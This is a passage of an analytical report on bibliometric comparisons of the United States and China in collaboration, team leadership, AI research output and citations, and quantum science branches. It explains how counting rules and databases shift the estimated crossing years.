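The formula subtracts *J* because *U* and *C* both include the joint papers. Affinity is 0 if the countries never work together and 1 if they write every paper together. The numbers in the table are invented.

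| Case | US papers | China's papers | Joint papers | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 200 | 20 | 20 / 680 = 2.9% |
| China doubles its output | 500 | 400 | 24 | 24 / 876 = 2.7% |
| Starting point plus 350 Chinese-language papers | 500 | 550 | 20 | 20 / 1,030 = 1.9% |

When China doubles its output in this example, the number of joint papers rises by a fifth, and their share of the American total rises from 4% to 4.8%. Affinity still falls, because the number of China's other papers grows faster. A lower affinity therefore does not necessarily mean that American and Chinese scientists are working together less often.

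Okamura found that affinity between the United States and China rose strongly in all 15 disciplines over most of the two decades. It was relatively high in particle physics and condensed matter physics and relatively low in aerospace, nuclear and marine engineering. American affinity with Japan hardly changed over the last decade of the data, even though the two countries published more joint papers.

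CNKI may account for some of the rise in affinity with China. Few papers in Chinese-language journals are likely to have American coauthors, so adding them lowers affinity, as in the last row of the table. When these papers disappeared from OpenAlex between 2011 and 2016, affinity would have risen again without any change in how scientists worked. Okamura did not adjust for this.

Around 2019, affinity between the United States and China began to fall in most disciplines. Okamura suggests this could reflect a "chilling effect" from measures the United States took around 2018 to stop technology from reaching China. Other research supports the idea. The number of scientists with posts in both countries fell sharply in 2021, and scientists of Chinese origin in the United States have reported growing fear about their position.

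The COVID-19 pandemic began soon after affinity started to fall. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024) found in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* that joint papers between the United States and China grew faster than those of any other pair of regions until the pandemic disrupted international collaboration. But the pandemic also affected American work with Japan, where Okamura reports only slight fluctuations in affinity, so the pandemic is unlikely to fully explain the fall.

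China's growth is a stronger alternative explanation. By the Board's count, the two countries' combined output rose by about 25% from 2017 to 2020, almost entirely because of China. Joint papers would have had to grow by roughly the same amount just to keep affinity steady. Axios' *A new world order for science* (2021) reported a *Nature* analysis suggesting that growth in collaboration between the two countries might be slowing. Slower growth would have been enough to lower affinity, even if the number of joint papers did not fall. The decline in affinity is real, but with data only to 2021, it is weak evidence that American policy reduced collaboration.

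### Who leads joint teams

Counts of joint papers do not show which country's scientists direct the work, so Wu and colleagues estimated which authors had led each team. They used OpenAlex data on nearly six million journal papers since 1990, each with authors in exactly two of 13 countries or regions.

They adapted a method from *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, which Evans wrote with two other researchers. Wu and colleagues took about 84,000 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* that stated what each author did. They treated authors who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote the research as leaders, and authors who collected data, performed experiments or gave comments as supporters.

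Most papers have no such statement, so Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict who led the work from nine facts about an author and the paper. These included the length of the author's career, the author's earlier publications and citations, and how many of the paper's references the author had cited before. Wu and colleagues counted an author as a leader if the model estimated the probability at above 0.65.

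By this measure, scientists at Chinese institutions made up about 30% of the leaders in joint work with the United States in 2010 and 45% in 2023. The published version of the study, *Shifting power asymmetries in scientific teams reveal China's rising leadership* (2025), gives the same percentages. Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists* (2025) reports that the number of likely leaders from China rose from 4,429 in 2010–2012 to 12,714 by 2023.

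In a test on papers the model had not seen, about 31% of the authors it identified as leaders had not reported a leading role, and it missed about 30% of those who had. Random errors would matter little across so many papers, but some of these errors may be systematic because the model relies partly on seniority and past citations. As Chinese scientists grew older and better known, it would have rated more of them as leaders even if the division of work within teams had stayed the same.

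Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to China's share of leaders, which rose by about 1.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, the share would rise from 45% in 2023 to 50% in 2027 or 2028. They made separate forecasts for technologies that the US National Science Foundation considers critical, including the three fields here.

| Field | China passes the US in annual works (Okamura) | China supplies half the leaders of joint teams (forecast by Wu and colleagues) |
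|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Around 2020 | Before 2030 |
| Quantum science | By 2021 | After 2029 |
| Biotechnology | By 2021 | 2030–2035 |

The two studies define the fields differently. Wu and colleagues' keywords for AI include robotics and regression, a common statistical method, and those for biotechnology include medical devices and nanotechnology. Wu and colleagues also used only journal papers by authors at universities, research institutes and think tanks. This leaves out conference papers and company researchers, both especially important in AI.

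The forecasts depend on the trend continuing, and they have already shifted between versions of the study. The 2024 version predicted equal shares of leaders in mathematics, physics and engineering between 2023 and 2026, but the published version puts this at 2031, according to Physics World. For chemistry and materials science, the date moved from between 2023 and 2025 to 2028. The order of the fields may be more reliable than the dates. In the forecasts, biotechnology reaches equal shares later than AI, and medicine is the last of the broad fields to do so, which fits the American lead in health research in the Board's figures.

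China's share of leaders also depends on how many scientists it contributes. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated a "lead premium", a country's share of the leaders minus its share of the supporters. If China supplied 45% of the leaders and 60% of the supporters, its premium would be minus 15 percentage points. They do not expect China to match the United States on this measure until after 2087.

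A straight line fitted to little more than a decade of data cannot support a forecast for 2087. At present, Chinese scientists in joint teams are still more likely than their American colleagues to have a supporting role, though some of this gap may reflect who joins international projects. A laboratory in China that assigns many students to a joint paper lowers the country's premium, even if its senior scientist directs the work.

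## Artificial intelligence: why some counts put the crossing in 2008 and others in 2020

Okamura's date of around 2020 is among the latest for AI. Other analysts put the crossing in 2006, 2008 or 2014. The dates vary so much mainly because the two countries published similar numbers of AI papers for about a decade, so adding or dropping one group of papers can move the crossing year a long way.

### The RAND count

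*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) counts AI papers in Scopus from 1962 to 2018. All three researchers worked at RAND, an American policy research institute. They took 64 search terms from the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning software library, and from the tutorials and workshops at three large AI conferences. For each term and year, they counted the papers from each country that had the term in the title, abstract or keywords, then added up the 64 counts. A joint paper counted for both countries.

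To measure growth, they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of each country's annual total:

ln *N* = *m* × year + *b*

Here *N* is the total, *m* is the growth rate and *b* sets the starting level. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year follows a straight line on this scale. Dividing 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) by *m* gives the doubling time. One line fitted the American data for the whole period. For China, Ish and colleagues let the slope change once, between 2008 and 2009, when its total met the American one.

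| Period | *m* | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1962–2018 | 0.105 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| China, 1981 to parity | 0.294 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| China, parity to 2018 | 0.073 | 7.5% | 9.6 years |

China's rapid growth started from very little, since before about 1990 it published fewer than 100 of these papers a year in English.

Ish and colleagues found it striking that China slowed just as it caught up. They suggest that something else may have limited both countries, such as the number of journals that accepted AI papers. But they chose the date of the bend in their fit, so it is poor evidence that the slowdown came exactly at parity. China's growth in the Board's count of all sciences also slowed sharply in 2011 and 2012, and the AI slowdown may have been part of this general one.

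The fit also does not show that China stayed ahead. China's slope after parity is lower than the American slope, though Ish and colleagues call the two rates similar. The difference should not be taken too literally, because the American slope is an average over 57 years and the gap between the slopes is only about twice the margin of error on China's change of pace. If both countries had started level in mid-2008, the fitted rates would put the United States about 36% ahead by 2018. The result is best read as parity in 2008–09, with neither country clearly ahead afterwards.

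### Parity topic by topic

Ish and colleagues also measured how many years China was behind on each search term. In 1987 the United States published 75 papers that mentioned neural networks, the layered programs behind much of modern AI. China first reached that number in 1993, when it published 220, so its lag for 1987 was six years. The average lag across the terms shrank by about 0.6 years a year, and the fitted line reaches zero in mid-2011.

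This date is later than 2008 because the average gives every term equal weight, while the total gives more weight to popular ones. Suppose the United States publishes 200 papers on neural networks and 60 on each of five other topics, and China publishes 400 on neural networks and 20 on each of the others. Each country has 500 papers, but China is behind in five of the six topics.

China's real output was lopsided in the same way. Both countries turned toward neural networks in the 1990s, but China did so much more heavily, and the variety of its topics fell sharply. American interest faded sooner. In the 2000s, China's mix of topics was closer to the American mix of the 1990s than to the American mix of the 2000s. The two converged after 2010, although in 2018 neural networks still made up a larger share of China's papers than any single topic did of American papers.

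Even mid-2011 may be too early, because the average includes a term only if China had matched the American number by 2018. It therefore leaves out topics in which China was still behind. This matters most for recent years, when China had had little time to catch up.

### How errors in the count affect the date

Adding up the terms counts many papers more than once. A paper that mentions deep learning, neural networks and machine translation counts three times. This does not distort the comparison if American and Chinese papers contain about the same number of terms on average, but Ish and colleagues did not test whether they do.

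Some terms also pick up papers from other sciences. "Birch" is a method of sorting data into groups, but also a tree. "Ordinary least squares" is a standard tool in economics. Ish and colleagues found psychology papers under "transfer learning" and were most concerned about "logistic regression", a statistical method common to many fields. They kept such terms because they thought further adjustments could add as much bias as they removed. Logistic regression is especially common in medical research, where the United States publishes heavily, so the stray papers probably raised the American total more than China's. Without them, the count might have shown parity before 2008.

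The search also covered only papers in English. A check against CNKI suggested that the Chinese-language literature was of similar size, and including it would move parity earlier too. Ish and colleagues searched Scopus without NCSES's filters against low-quality outlets. Those filters affect China's count more, so applying them would move parity later. The count also does not factor in citations.

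Before the crossing, China was gaining on the United States by about 21% a year, so a 10% correction in China's favor would move the crossing only six months earlier. A 10% correction against China could delay it by many years, because China's growth slowed in 2008 and would have left it just short of the United States.

### The official American count of AI articles

NCSES uses a much narrower definition of AI, counting only papers in the journals and conference proceedings that Scopus classes as AI. Boothby and Schneider's *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields* reports whole counts for 2003 to 2022. World output grew about twelvefold over that period, to 123,402 papers in 2022. China published 42,524 of those, India 22,557 and the United States 12,642.

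Over the full twenty years, China published 274,096 AI papers and the United States 133,601, according to the National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023). The two countries wrote 13,631 of these together, more than any other pair.

Neither publication gives a crossing year, but the totals limit when it could have been. China led by 29,882 papers in 2022 and by 140,495 over the whole period. If its annual lead was never larger than in 2022, China needed at least five years ahead to reach that total, so it must have passed the United States by 2018. If the lead grew by the same amount every year, it would have begun around 2014. Any American leads early in the period would make the date earlier, since China would have had to offset them.

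### Shares of the world's AI papers from 2000 to 2025

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, by the independent researcher Jason Hung, gives both the earliest date and one of the latest. Hung used OpenAlex data that the OECD prepares for its website on AI policy. A paper counts as AI if OpenAlex's software has tagged it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. Papers on computer vision or speech recognition count only if they also have one of those tags.

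| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.9% | 27.6% |
| 2005 | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| 2010 | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| 2015 | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 2020 | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 35.9% | 12.0% |

China passed the United States between 2005 and 2006. The Bertelsmann Foundation infographic *AI Research and Development in the U.S., EU and China* shows the same crossing in absolute numbers, with 58,067 Chinese publications in 2006 and 52,671 American ones. By 2010 China's share was nearly double the American share. The two were almost level in 2016 and 2017, and China pulled clearly ahead only after 2020. If the United States edged in front during the near tie, a strict definition would put the crossing in 2017 or later instead of 2006.

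These shares cover only papers with a known institution. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* says that about 51% of AI publications have this information. An earlier OECD note, *OECD.AI data from partners*, gave the same figure for the Microsoft database that OpenAlex replaced, so the OECD may not have measured it again for OpenAlex.

### Why the dates differ

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that China overtook the United States in 2014 among papers whose authors were all from one country, and in 2015 when international papers were included. They used DBLP, a curated bibliography of computer science, where they found 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 in journals and conference proceedings, and kept only papers for which they could identify every author's country. American output levelled off around 2011 while China's kept rising.

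| Count | Database | What counts as AI | Counting | When China drew level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | OpenAlex | Papers tagged AI or machine learning | Fractional | 2005–06, then a near tie in 2016–17 |
| Ish and colleagues, total | Scopus | 64 search terms | Whole | 2008–09 |
| Ish and colleagues, average lag | Scopus | 64 search terms | Whole | Mid-2011 |
| Min and colleagues | DBLP | AI and four related subfields | One country alone | 2014 |
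| Min and colleagues | DBLP | AI and four related subfields | With international papers | 2015 |
| Boothby and Schneider | Scopus | Journals and proceedings classed as AI | Whole | By 2018 at the latest |
| Okamura | OpenAlex | AI and its subtopics | Whole | Around 2020 |

Hung and Okamura used the same database but date the crossing about fourteen years apart. Papers in Chinese probably explain most of the difference. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, about half of China's 2011 papers in OpenAlex came from journals that had vanished or nearly vanished from the database by 2016, and most of those papers had come from CNKI. If the same proportion applied to AI in 2010, removing such papers would cut China's share from 28.7% to about 14% of the original total, just below the American 14.9%. The proportion in AI may have been lower, and anything under 48% would have left China ahead that year.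 In 2006, however, losing a tenth of its papers would have put China behind. By 2015 China's lead was so small that removing CNKI's papers would eliminate it even if they made up only a twelfth of China's total.

The 2006 crossing in Hung's data is therefore valid for a database that included many papers in Chinese, but it is weak evidence of when China passed the United States in English-language papers. For that comparison, the relevant part of Hung's data starts around 2016, when the countries were nearly level.

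The counting rule can explain the rest of the gap. Hung's fractional counts put China ahead in 2020, with a share of 20.6% to the United States' 18.5%. According to Boothby and Schneider, 37% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had a foreign coauthor, compared with 17% of China's. If foreign coauthors receive half the credit for such papers under fractional counting, switching to whole counting would raise the American total by about 23% and China's by 9%, making the two countries almost exactly equal in 2020. Okamura, who used whole counting, found that China moved ahead that same year. The match is partly luck, because Okamura also defined AI more broadly, but the calculation shows that the counting rule alone could erase a lead as small as China's in 2020.

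The rule matters less in most other years. It moved the crossing by only one year in Min and colleagues' count, because China was gaining quickly in 2014.

A wider definition of AI tends to narrow China's lead over the United States. The BFNA infographic lists 155,487 AI publications for China and 81,130 for the United States in 2022. That is 3.7 times the NCSES count for China in the same year and 6.4 times the count for the United States, which reduces China's lead from more than three to one to less than two to one. Some of the difference must come from the databases, but it also suggests that a larger share of American than of Chinese AI research appears outside the journals and proceedings that Scopus classes as AI. Papers on neural networks for reading medical scans are a likely example, since American researchers publish so much in medicine.

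The type of document counted probably matters least. The OECD's data include books, preprints and papers from outlets of unknown quality, which Min and colleagues left out. But Okamura's curves for journal papers alone have much the same shape as those for all works.

Each of these choices has some justification. For research in all languages, China was probably ahead by 2006, perhaps earlier, because OpenAlex includes only part of CNKI. For papers in English, the United States and China were close from about 2008 until the late 2010s, and the evidence does not support a precise date for the crossing. By 2020 or soon after, China led in every count that extends that far.

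### The 2017 national plan

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, announced a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Min and colleagues describe it as the first Chinese state policy with artificial intelligence in its title. The plan called for new algorithms and AI systems, better training for researchers, technical standards and rules for ethical use. An industry ministry followed it the same year with a three-year action plan. Earlier Chinese policies had touched on AI, including a 2015 program for advanced manufacturing and a 2016 plan for AI in internet services. The United States had published its own national strategy for AI research in 2016.

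The plan came about nine years after parity in the RAND count and two or three years after the crossing in DBLP. In Hung's data it falls in the middle of the near tie. It could have helped China overtake the United States only by Okamura's dates, which put the crossing about three years after the plan.

Ish and colleagues found no change in either country's growth that coincided with the start of political competition over AI, but their data end in 2018, only one full year after the plan. Min and colleagues, whose data run one year longer, found that the American share of AI papers stopped falling after 2017 and began to rise. They also warn against attributing changes in the trend to particular policies, because papers appear several years after the research is funded.

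A delay of that length would fit Hung's figures. China's share rose by only 3.6 percentage points from 2015 to 2020, then by 15.3 points from 2020 to 2025. The sharpest rise was in 2022, from 23.7% to 29.2%.

But AI research had begun to grow faster worldwide before the plan. The number of AI publications grew by 10% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 23% a year from 2015 to 2018, according to an OECD study summarized by the think tank ITIF (2020). China was also gaining in science generally. From 2020 to 2024, its share of all papers rose from 23% to 31% in the Board's count, while its share of AI papers rose from 21% to 33% in Hung's data. The comparison is loose because the databases differ, but China's gain across all fields was more than half as large as its gain in AI.

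The remainder could be an effect of the plan, but AI was already a Chinese strength. In Min and colleagues' data, China passed the United States in AI three years before it did in computer science as a whole. Researchers who were already moving into AI faster than into the rest of computing might have kept doing so without a national plan. Changes in OpenAlex also make the latest years harder to interpret, because the OECD reports a drop in the database's records in 2024.

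## Artificial intelligence today: the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is a common source for how far China now leads in AI papers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States. The country is unknown for another 39.3%, so China's lead needs checking before anyone relies on it.

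### How the Index finds AI papers

Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex, keeping only those in English that OpenAlex labels as computer science. It then runs the CSO Classifier, a program that compares each title and abstract with a list of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of which belong to AI. The topics form a hierarchy that an algorithm built from 16 million publications.

The classifier first looks for topics that the paper names outright, such as "neural network". It then finds related topics that the paper does not name by using word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Finally, it drops topics that fit badly with the rest and adds the broader topics that the remaining ones belong to.

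Unlike Lu and colleagues' classifier, this one does not learn from papers that people have labelled, so its results depend heavily on the list of topics. The restriction to computer science matters too. Stanford HAI acknowledged in the previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), that it may miss AI research in fields such as the social sciences. The omission of medicine, an American strength, probably matters more for a comparison with China.

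The Index uses whole counting, which gives each country on a joint paper a full credit, yet its national shares add up to exactly 100%. Each figure must therefore be a share of all credits. With about 258,000 papers in total, China's 17.8% means at least 45,800 papers and the American 7.3% at least 18,800. The true numbers are somewhat higher because joint papers make the total number of credits larger than the number of papers.

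### Papers and citations in 2024

The number of AI papers rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 41% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex. Europe had 11.1% of the 2024 total, India had 7.6%, and the United States had slightly less than India.

China also led in citations, but by much less. Chinese papers received 20.6% of citations, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.16 for China and 1.73 for the United States, so the average American paper had about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The 2023 figures give nearly the same ratio. Part of the American advantage probably comes from foreign coauthors, since international papers tend to attract more citations and make up a larger share of American output than of Chinese output.

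### Papers with no known country

Stanford HAI lists several reasons why OpenAlex may have no country for a paper, including missing or unusual institution names, papers signed by a group, and authors who have published very little. OpenAlex sometimes infers an institution from an author's recent papers, which it cannot do for a newcomer.

The simplest treatment is to leave out the papers whose country is unknown, which assumes that they divide among countries as the others do. Of the remaining 60.75% of credits, China's share is 17.76 / 60.75, or 29.2%, and the American share is 7.29 / 60.75, or 12.0%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* also puts the United States at 12.0% in 2025, and the United States and the European Union together at under 25%, well below China's share.

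The assumption could be wrong, but it would have to be very wrong to remove China's lead. Let *u* be the American share of the unknown papers and *c* the Chinese share. The two countries are level when:

7.29 + 39.25*u* = 17.76 + 39.25*c*

*u* − *c* = 10.47 / 39.25 = 0.267

The American share of the papers whose country is unknown would have to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points. If China had written 12% of them, the United States would need to have written 39%, more than three times its share of the papers whose country is known.

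The evidence suggests that the papers with no recorded institution are not mostly American. In 2023 they made up 20.7% of the total but received only 7.5% of the citations. A mostly American group should have had a larger share of citations than of papers, though records that lack an institution may also be missing some citations. The undercount of Chinese institutions in OpenAlex's 2022 data also suggests that the group is not mostly American, though that undercount covered all fields, not just AI.

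### Why China's share seemed to fall

The often-quoted figure of 23.2% for China comes from the 2025 edition and refers to papers from 2023. Comparing it with the 17.8% for 2024 suggests that China's share fell by almost a quarter in a year.

| | 2023, all papers | 2023, country known | 2024, all papers | 2024, country known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
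| India | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | – | 39.3% | – |

China's share of the papers with a known country did not change. The share of papers with no known country nearly doubled, which lowered every other share of the full total. Stanford HAI says this increase probably reflects changes in OpenAlex's records, which fits Jahn's finding that missing affiliations became much more common for papers published since 2024. Growth in preprints explains at most a small part of the increase. Works outside journals and conferences rose from about 24% to 30% of the total, which could account for less than a third of the rise in unknown papers even if none of the extra works had a known country.

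The gaps in the data have also weakened the evidence for China's lead. To erase that lead, the American share of papers whose country is unknown would have had to exceed China's by 68 percentage points on the 2023 figures, compared with 27 points a year later.

The records seem to have gone missing unevenly. Excluding papers whose sector is unknown, the share of China's AI papers from universities and other academic institutions fell from 84% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, and the American share fell from 76% to 51%. Research does not move between sectors that quickly, so either OpenAlex lost university addresses in particular, or Stanford HAI sorted institutions differently in the two editions. If university addresses did go missing, then because a larger share of China's AI papers came from universities, China probably lost slightly more than the United States, which would make 29% a little too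 low.

The 2026 edition also reports that the American share fell by 3 percentage points, but the published figures, 9.2% and 7.3%, give a fall of 1.9 points. A later revision to the 2023 data could explain the discrepancy, which is another reason not to infer a trend from two editions.

### The 100 most-cited papers

China's lead disappears in the Index's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year.

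| Year of publication | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

For 2022, the United States had more of the 100 most cited AI papers (58 to China's 34), but China reportedly had about twice as many papers in the top 1%. Both can be true because the top 1% is a much larger group, about 2,000 papers by the Index's totals. If China had 1,000 of these and the United States 500, about 3% of China's papers in the top 1% would also be in the top 100, compared with 12% of the American ones.

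A lead of five papers is also small enough that minor choices in compiling the list could decide it. Stanford HAI took the 150 most-cited papers of each year from OpenAlex, consulted the search engines Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cut the list to 100 after a review. The count of American papers for 2022 has already changed, from 59 in the 2025 edition to 58.

Hong Kong makes a bigger difference. The Index lists it separately from China, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of these probably had coauthors in mainland China and are already counted in China's 41. But if just six did not, adding Hong Kong's papers would put China ahead by 47 to 46.

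For this list, the Index also assigns each organization to the country where it has its headquarters. It would credit a paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory to the United States, while most other counts would credit it to China. Microsoft contributed to five of the 2024 papers, but it is unclear how many, if any, came from Beijing.

The ten leading countries and regions had 127 credits between them for the 2023 papers and 155 for the 2024 papers, probably because the more recent papers had authors in more countries. Under whole counting, this would have helped to raise China's count from 34 to 41. The American count fell by four even though there were more credits to share, which makes the decline more striking.

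Secrecy may partly explain that decline. Companies alone wrote 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021, 19 in 2022, seven in 2023 and six in 2024, and Stanford HAI says many industrial laboratories now publish less often or in less detail. The most-cited papers of 2023 included technical reports on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. When such companies stop publishing, American researchers lose places on the list without necessarily doing less important work. American developers still released 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese developers, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

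### The Allen Institute's forecasts

In 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They expected China to lead in the most-cited 50% of papers that year, in the top 10% in early 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

The study used more than two million AI papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, the database that OpenAlex replaced. It ranked each year's papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the top 10%. The American share fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's reached 26.5%. The study then fitted a straight line to each country's share over the last five years of data and extended the lines until they crossed.

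The extrapolation was short for the top 10%, where the two countries were 2.5 points apart, but long for the top 1%, where it used five years of data to forecast seven years ahead. The last year of data was also the weakest, because the database dated from February 2019 and a paper from 2018 had had at most about fourteen months to collect citations.

Cady and Etzioni identified each institution's country mainly by its web address. They counted an institution as American if its address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if it ended in .cn or .hk or if the institution's name contained certain words, such as "Chinese" or "Beijing". This rule left out American institutions with .gov and .org addresses, including the Allen Institute itself, so it probably made China's crossing dates too early. It also counted Chinese companies with .com addresses as American, but fewer than 2% of Chinese papers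 had any .com affiliation.

Cady and Etzioni dated China's lead in total papers to 2006, the same year as in Jason Hung's OpenAlex count. This is weak confirmation, because the two counts share much of their older data. Cady and Etzioni also counted any paper in simplified Chinese as Chinese. Their Chinese total peaked in 2010, close to the false peak that papers from CNKI later produced in OpenAlex.

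The forecast for the top 1% seems to have been too cautious, if China did lead that group two to one by 2022, but the one for the top 10% may have been too early. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites a May 2021 follow-up by Etzioni and Jiangjiang Yang titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research". The title suggests that China was still behind on at least some measures more than a year after the predicted date.

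For the top 100, the same method fits a straight line through the four American leads, from 31 down to 5. The line reaches zero late in 2024, which would put China ahead among papers from 2025. Four points are even weaker evidence than five, and a handful of papers can change any of them.

Cady and Etzioni thought citation counts might understate China's progress because citations take time to accumulate. They also planned to study whether researchers prefer to cite colleagues of their own nationality. If researchers do, a country whose research workforce is growing fast will gain citations at home even if its influence abroad does not grow. This effect would be weakest among the very most-cited papers, which need citations from all over the world, and it may be one reason China's lead appeared later there.

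### Digital Science's count

A July 2025 report by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, shows a larger lead for China than the Index does. Hook used Dimensions, the company's own database. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), he found that China had 30,000 AI researchers and published more AI papers in 2024 than the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined.

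In the Index, the United States and Europe together have 18.4% of the 2024 papers, just above China's 17.8%. But the Index counts countries outside the European Union, such as Switzerland and Norway, as part of Europe. Without them, China might be ahead in the Index too, so the two sources are closer on this point than they first appear.

The AI Index and Hook's data differ more on what counts as AI. Hook's total grew from just under 10,000 papers in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, according to EducationWorld. The 2024 figure is less than a quarter of the Index's 258,000. Narrow definitions of AI tend to favor China, so the smaller selection of papers may explain some of its stronger position in Hook's data.

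The widest gap is in citations. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* gives China over 40% of the world's "citation attention" in AI, about twice its share in the Index. The unknown papers cannot explain much of this unless their share of citations in 2024 was far above the 7.5% of the year before. The two percentages may instead be calculated differently. In the Index, the countries' shares of citations add up to 100%. If Hook credited each country with every citation to a paper with at least one author from that country, the shares would overlap and could add up to much more. The overlap would be large, because China is the main foreign partner in AI research for the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

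## Quantum science: communication, computing and sensing

China has published far more than the United States on quantum communication since at least 2011. In quantum computing the two countries publish similar numbers of papers, but the American ones are cited much more. A single count for "quantum science" doesn't show this difference, and it includes a lot of physics that has little to do with either technology.

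### The three branches

Quantum physics describes matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. At that scale a particle can be in a combination of several states, called a superposition. Particles can also be entangled, which means measurements on them are linked even when the particles are far apart.

Quantum communication sends quantum states over a distance, almost always as photons, the particles of light. Its main use so far is quantum key distribution (QKD). The sender encodes random bits in single photons, and the receiver measures them. An eavesdropper who intercepts the photons disturbs some of them, which causes errors that the two parties can detect. If they find errors, they discard the bits and start again. Otherwise they use the bits as a key to encrypt an ordinary message. Real equipment has repeatedly had flaws that an attacker could exploit, and the US National Security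 Agency does not support QKD for national security systems.

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Three ordinary bits hold one of eight combinations, while three qubits can be in a superposition of all eight. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so a quantum computer is much faster than an ordinary one only for certain problems. One of these is factoring large numbers, and a machine that could factor the numbers used in encryption would break much of today's encryption. Even slight disturbances can make qubits lose their state.

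Quantum sensing makes use of that fragility. Quantum states react to tiny disturbances, so sensors based on them can measure gravity, magnetic fields and time very precisely.

### Quantum physics and quantum technology

Most studies of quantum technology cover only devices that control particles individually. They exclude transistors and lasers, which depend on quantum physics but use the collective behavior of huge numbers of particles. A chemist who uses quantum mechanics to calculate a molecule's energy is doing quantum science, but not quantum technology.

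In *Quantum technology 2.0*, Scheidsteger, Haunschild and colleagues (2021) rejected an earlier study's method of counting every paper with "quantum" in its title, abstract or keywords. They ran 14 narrower searches in Web of Science and found 54,598 papers from 1980 to 2018, including conference papers. Okamura's quantum category, in which China had passed the United States by 2021, is much closer to the earlier study's broad method.

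Scheidsteger and colleagues do not state the two countries' shares in their text, but they compare each country's share of quantum technology papers (*q*) with its share of all papers in Web of Science (*w*). For China from 2000 to 2018, the difference *q* − *w* was 6.9 percentage points and the ratio *q*/*w* was 1.71. Hence:

*w* = 6.9 / 0.71 = 9.7%

*q* = 9.7% + 6.9% = 16.6%

By the same calculation, the United States accounted for about 25% of all papers and 19% of those on quantum technology. Over those years it was far ahead in science as a whole, but only slightly ahead in quantum technology.

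Quantum science does not divide naturally into branches. *The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies* (2019), for example, sorts papers into communication, computing and the physical construction of quantum systems, with no separate group for sensing.

### Papers by branch, 2011 to 2020

Parker, Gonzales and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed count in RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*. They found 46,016 journal papers from 2011 to 2020 in Web of Science. For computing, they began with papers containing "quantum comput*" (the asterisk stands for any ending) and collected the author-supplied keywords. Two experts independently judged the 425 most common and settled on 102 for the final search. Parker and colleagues did the same for the other branches and used whole counting throughout. Their top 10% is the most-cited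 tenth of each year's papers.

| Branch | China, papers | US, papers | World, papers | China, top 10% | US, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 6,440 | 2,524 | 16,912 | 577 | 433 |
| Computing | 7,050 | 7,319 | 28,388 | 630 | 1,381 |
| Sensing | 1,539 | 1,240 | 5,130 | 148 | 235 |

China published more papers than the United States in quantum communication and sensing. The United States had more of the most-cited papers in computing and sensing, while China had more in communication. In every branch, American papers were more likely to be highly cited. Between 17% and 19% of them ranked in the top 10% by citations, compared with 9% to 10% of Chinese papers. China led in highly cited communication papers because it published so many papers in that branch.

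The smaller gaps depend on the search terms. The computing search includes "d-wave", presumably to catch papers about the Canadian company D-Wave, but physicists also use the term for a type of superconductivity. The American lead in computing was only 269 papers, so papers on superconductivity could have produced it.

In sensing, 41% of China's papers were about quantum imaging, which includes quantum radar, compared with 16% of American papers. Without the imaging papers, the United States would lead by about 1,040 papers to 900. The search also did not include a term for atomic clocks, although Parker and colleagues class timing as part of sensing. Clocks are an American strength, according to ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies*.

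### Estimating the crossing years

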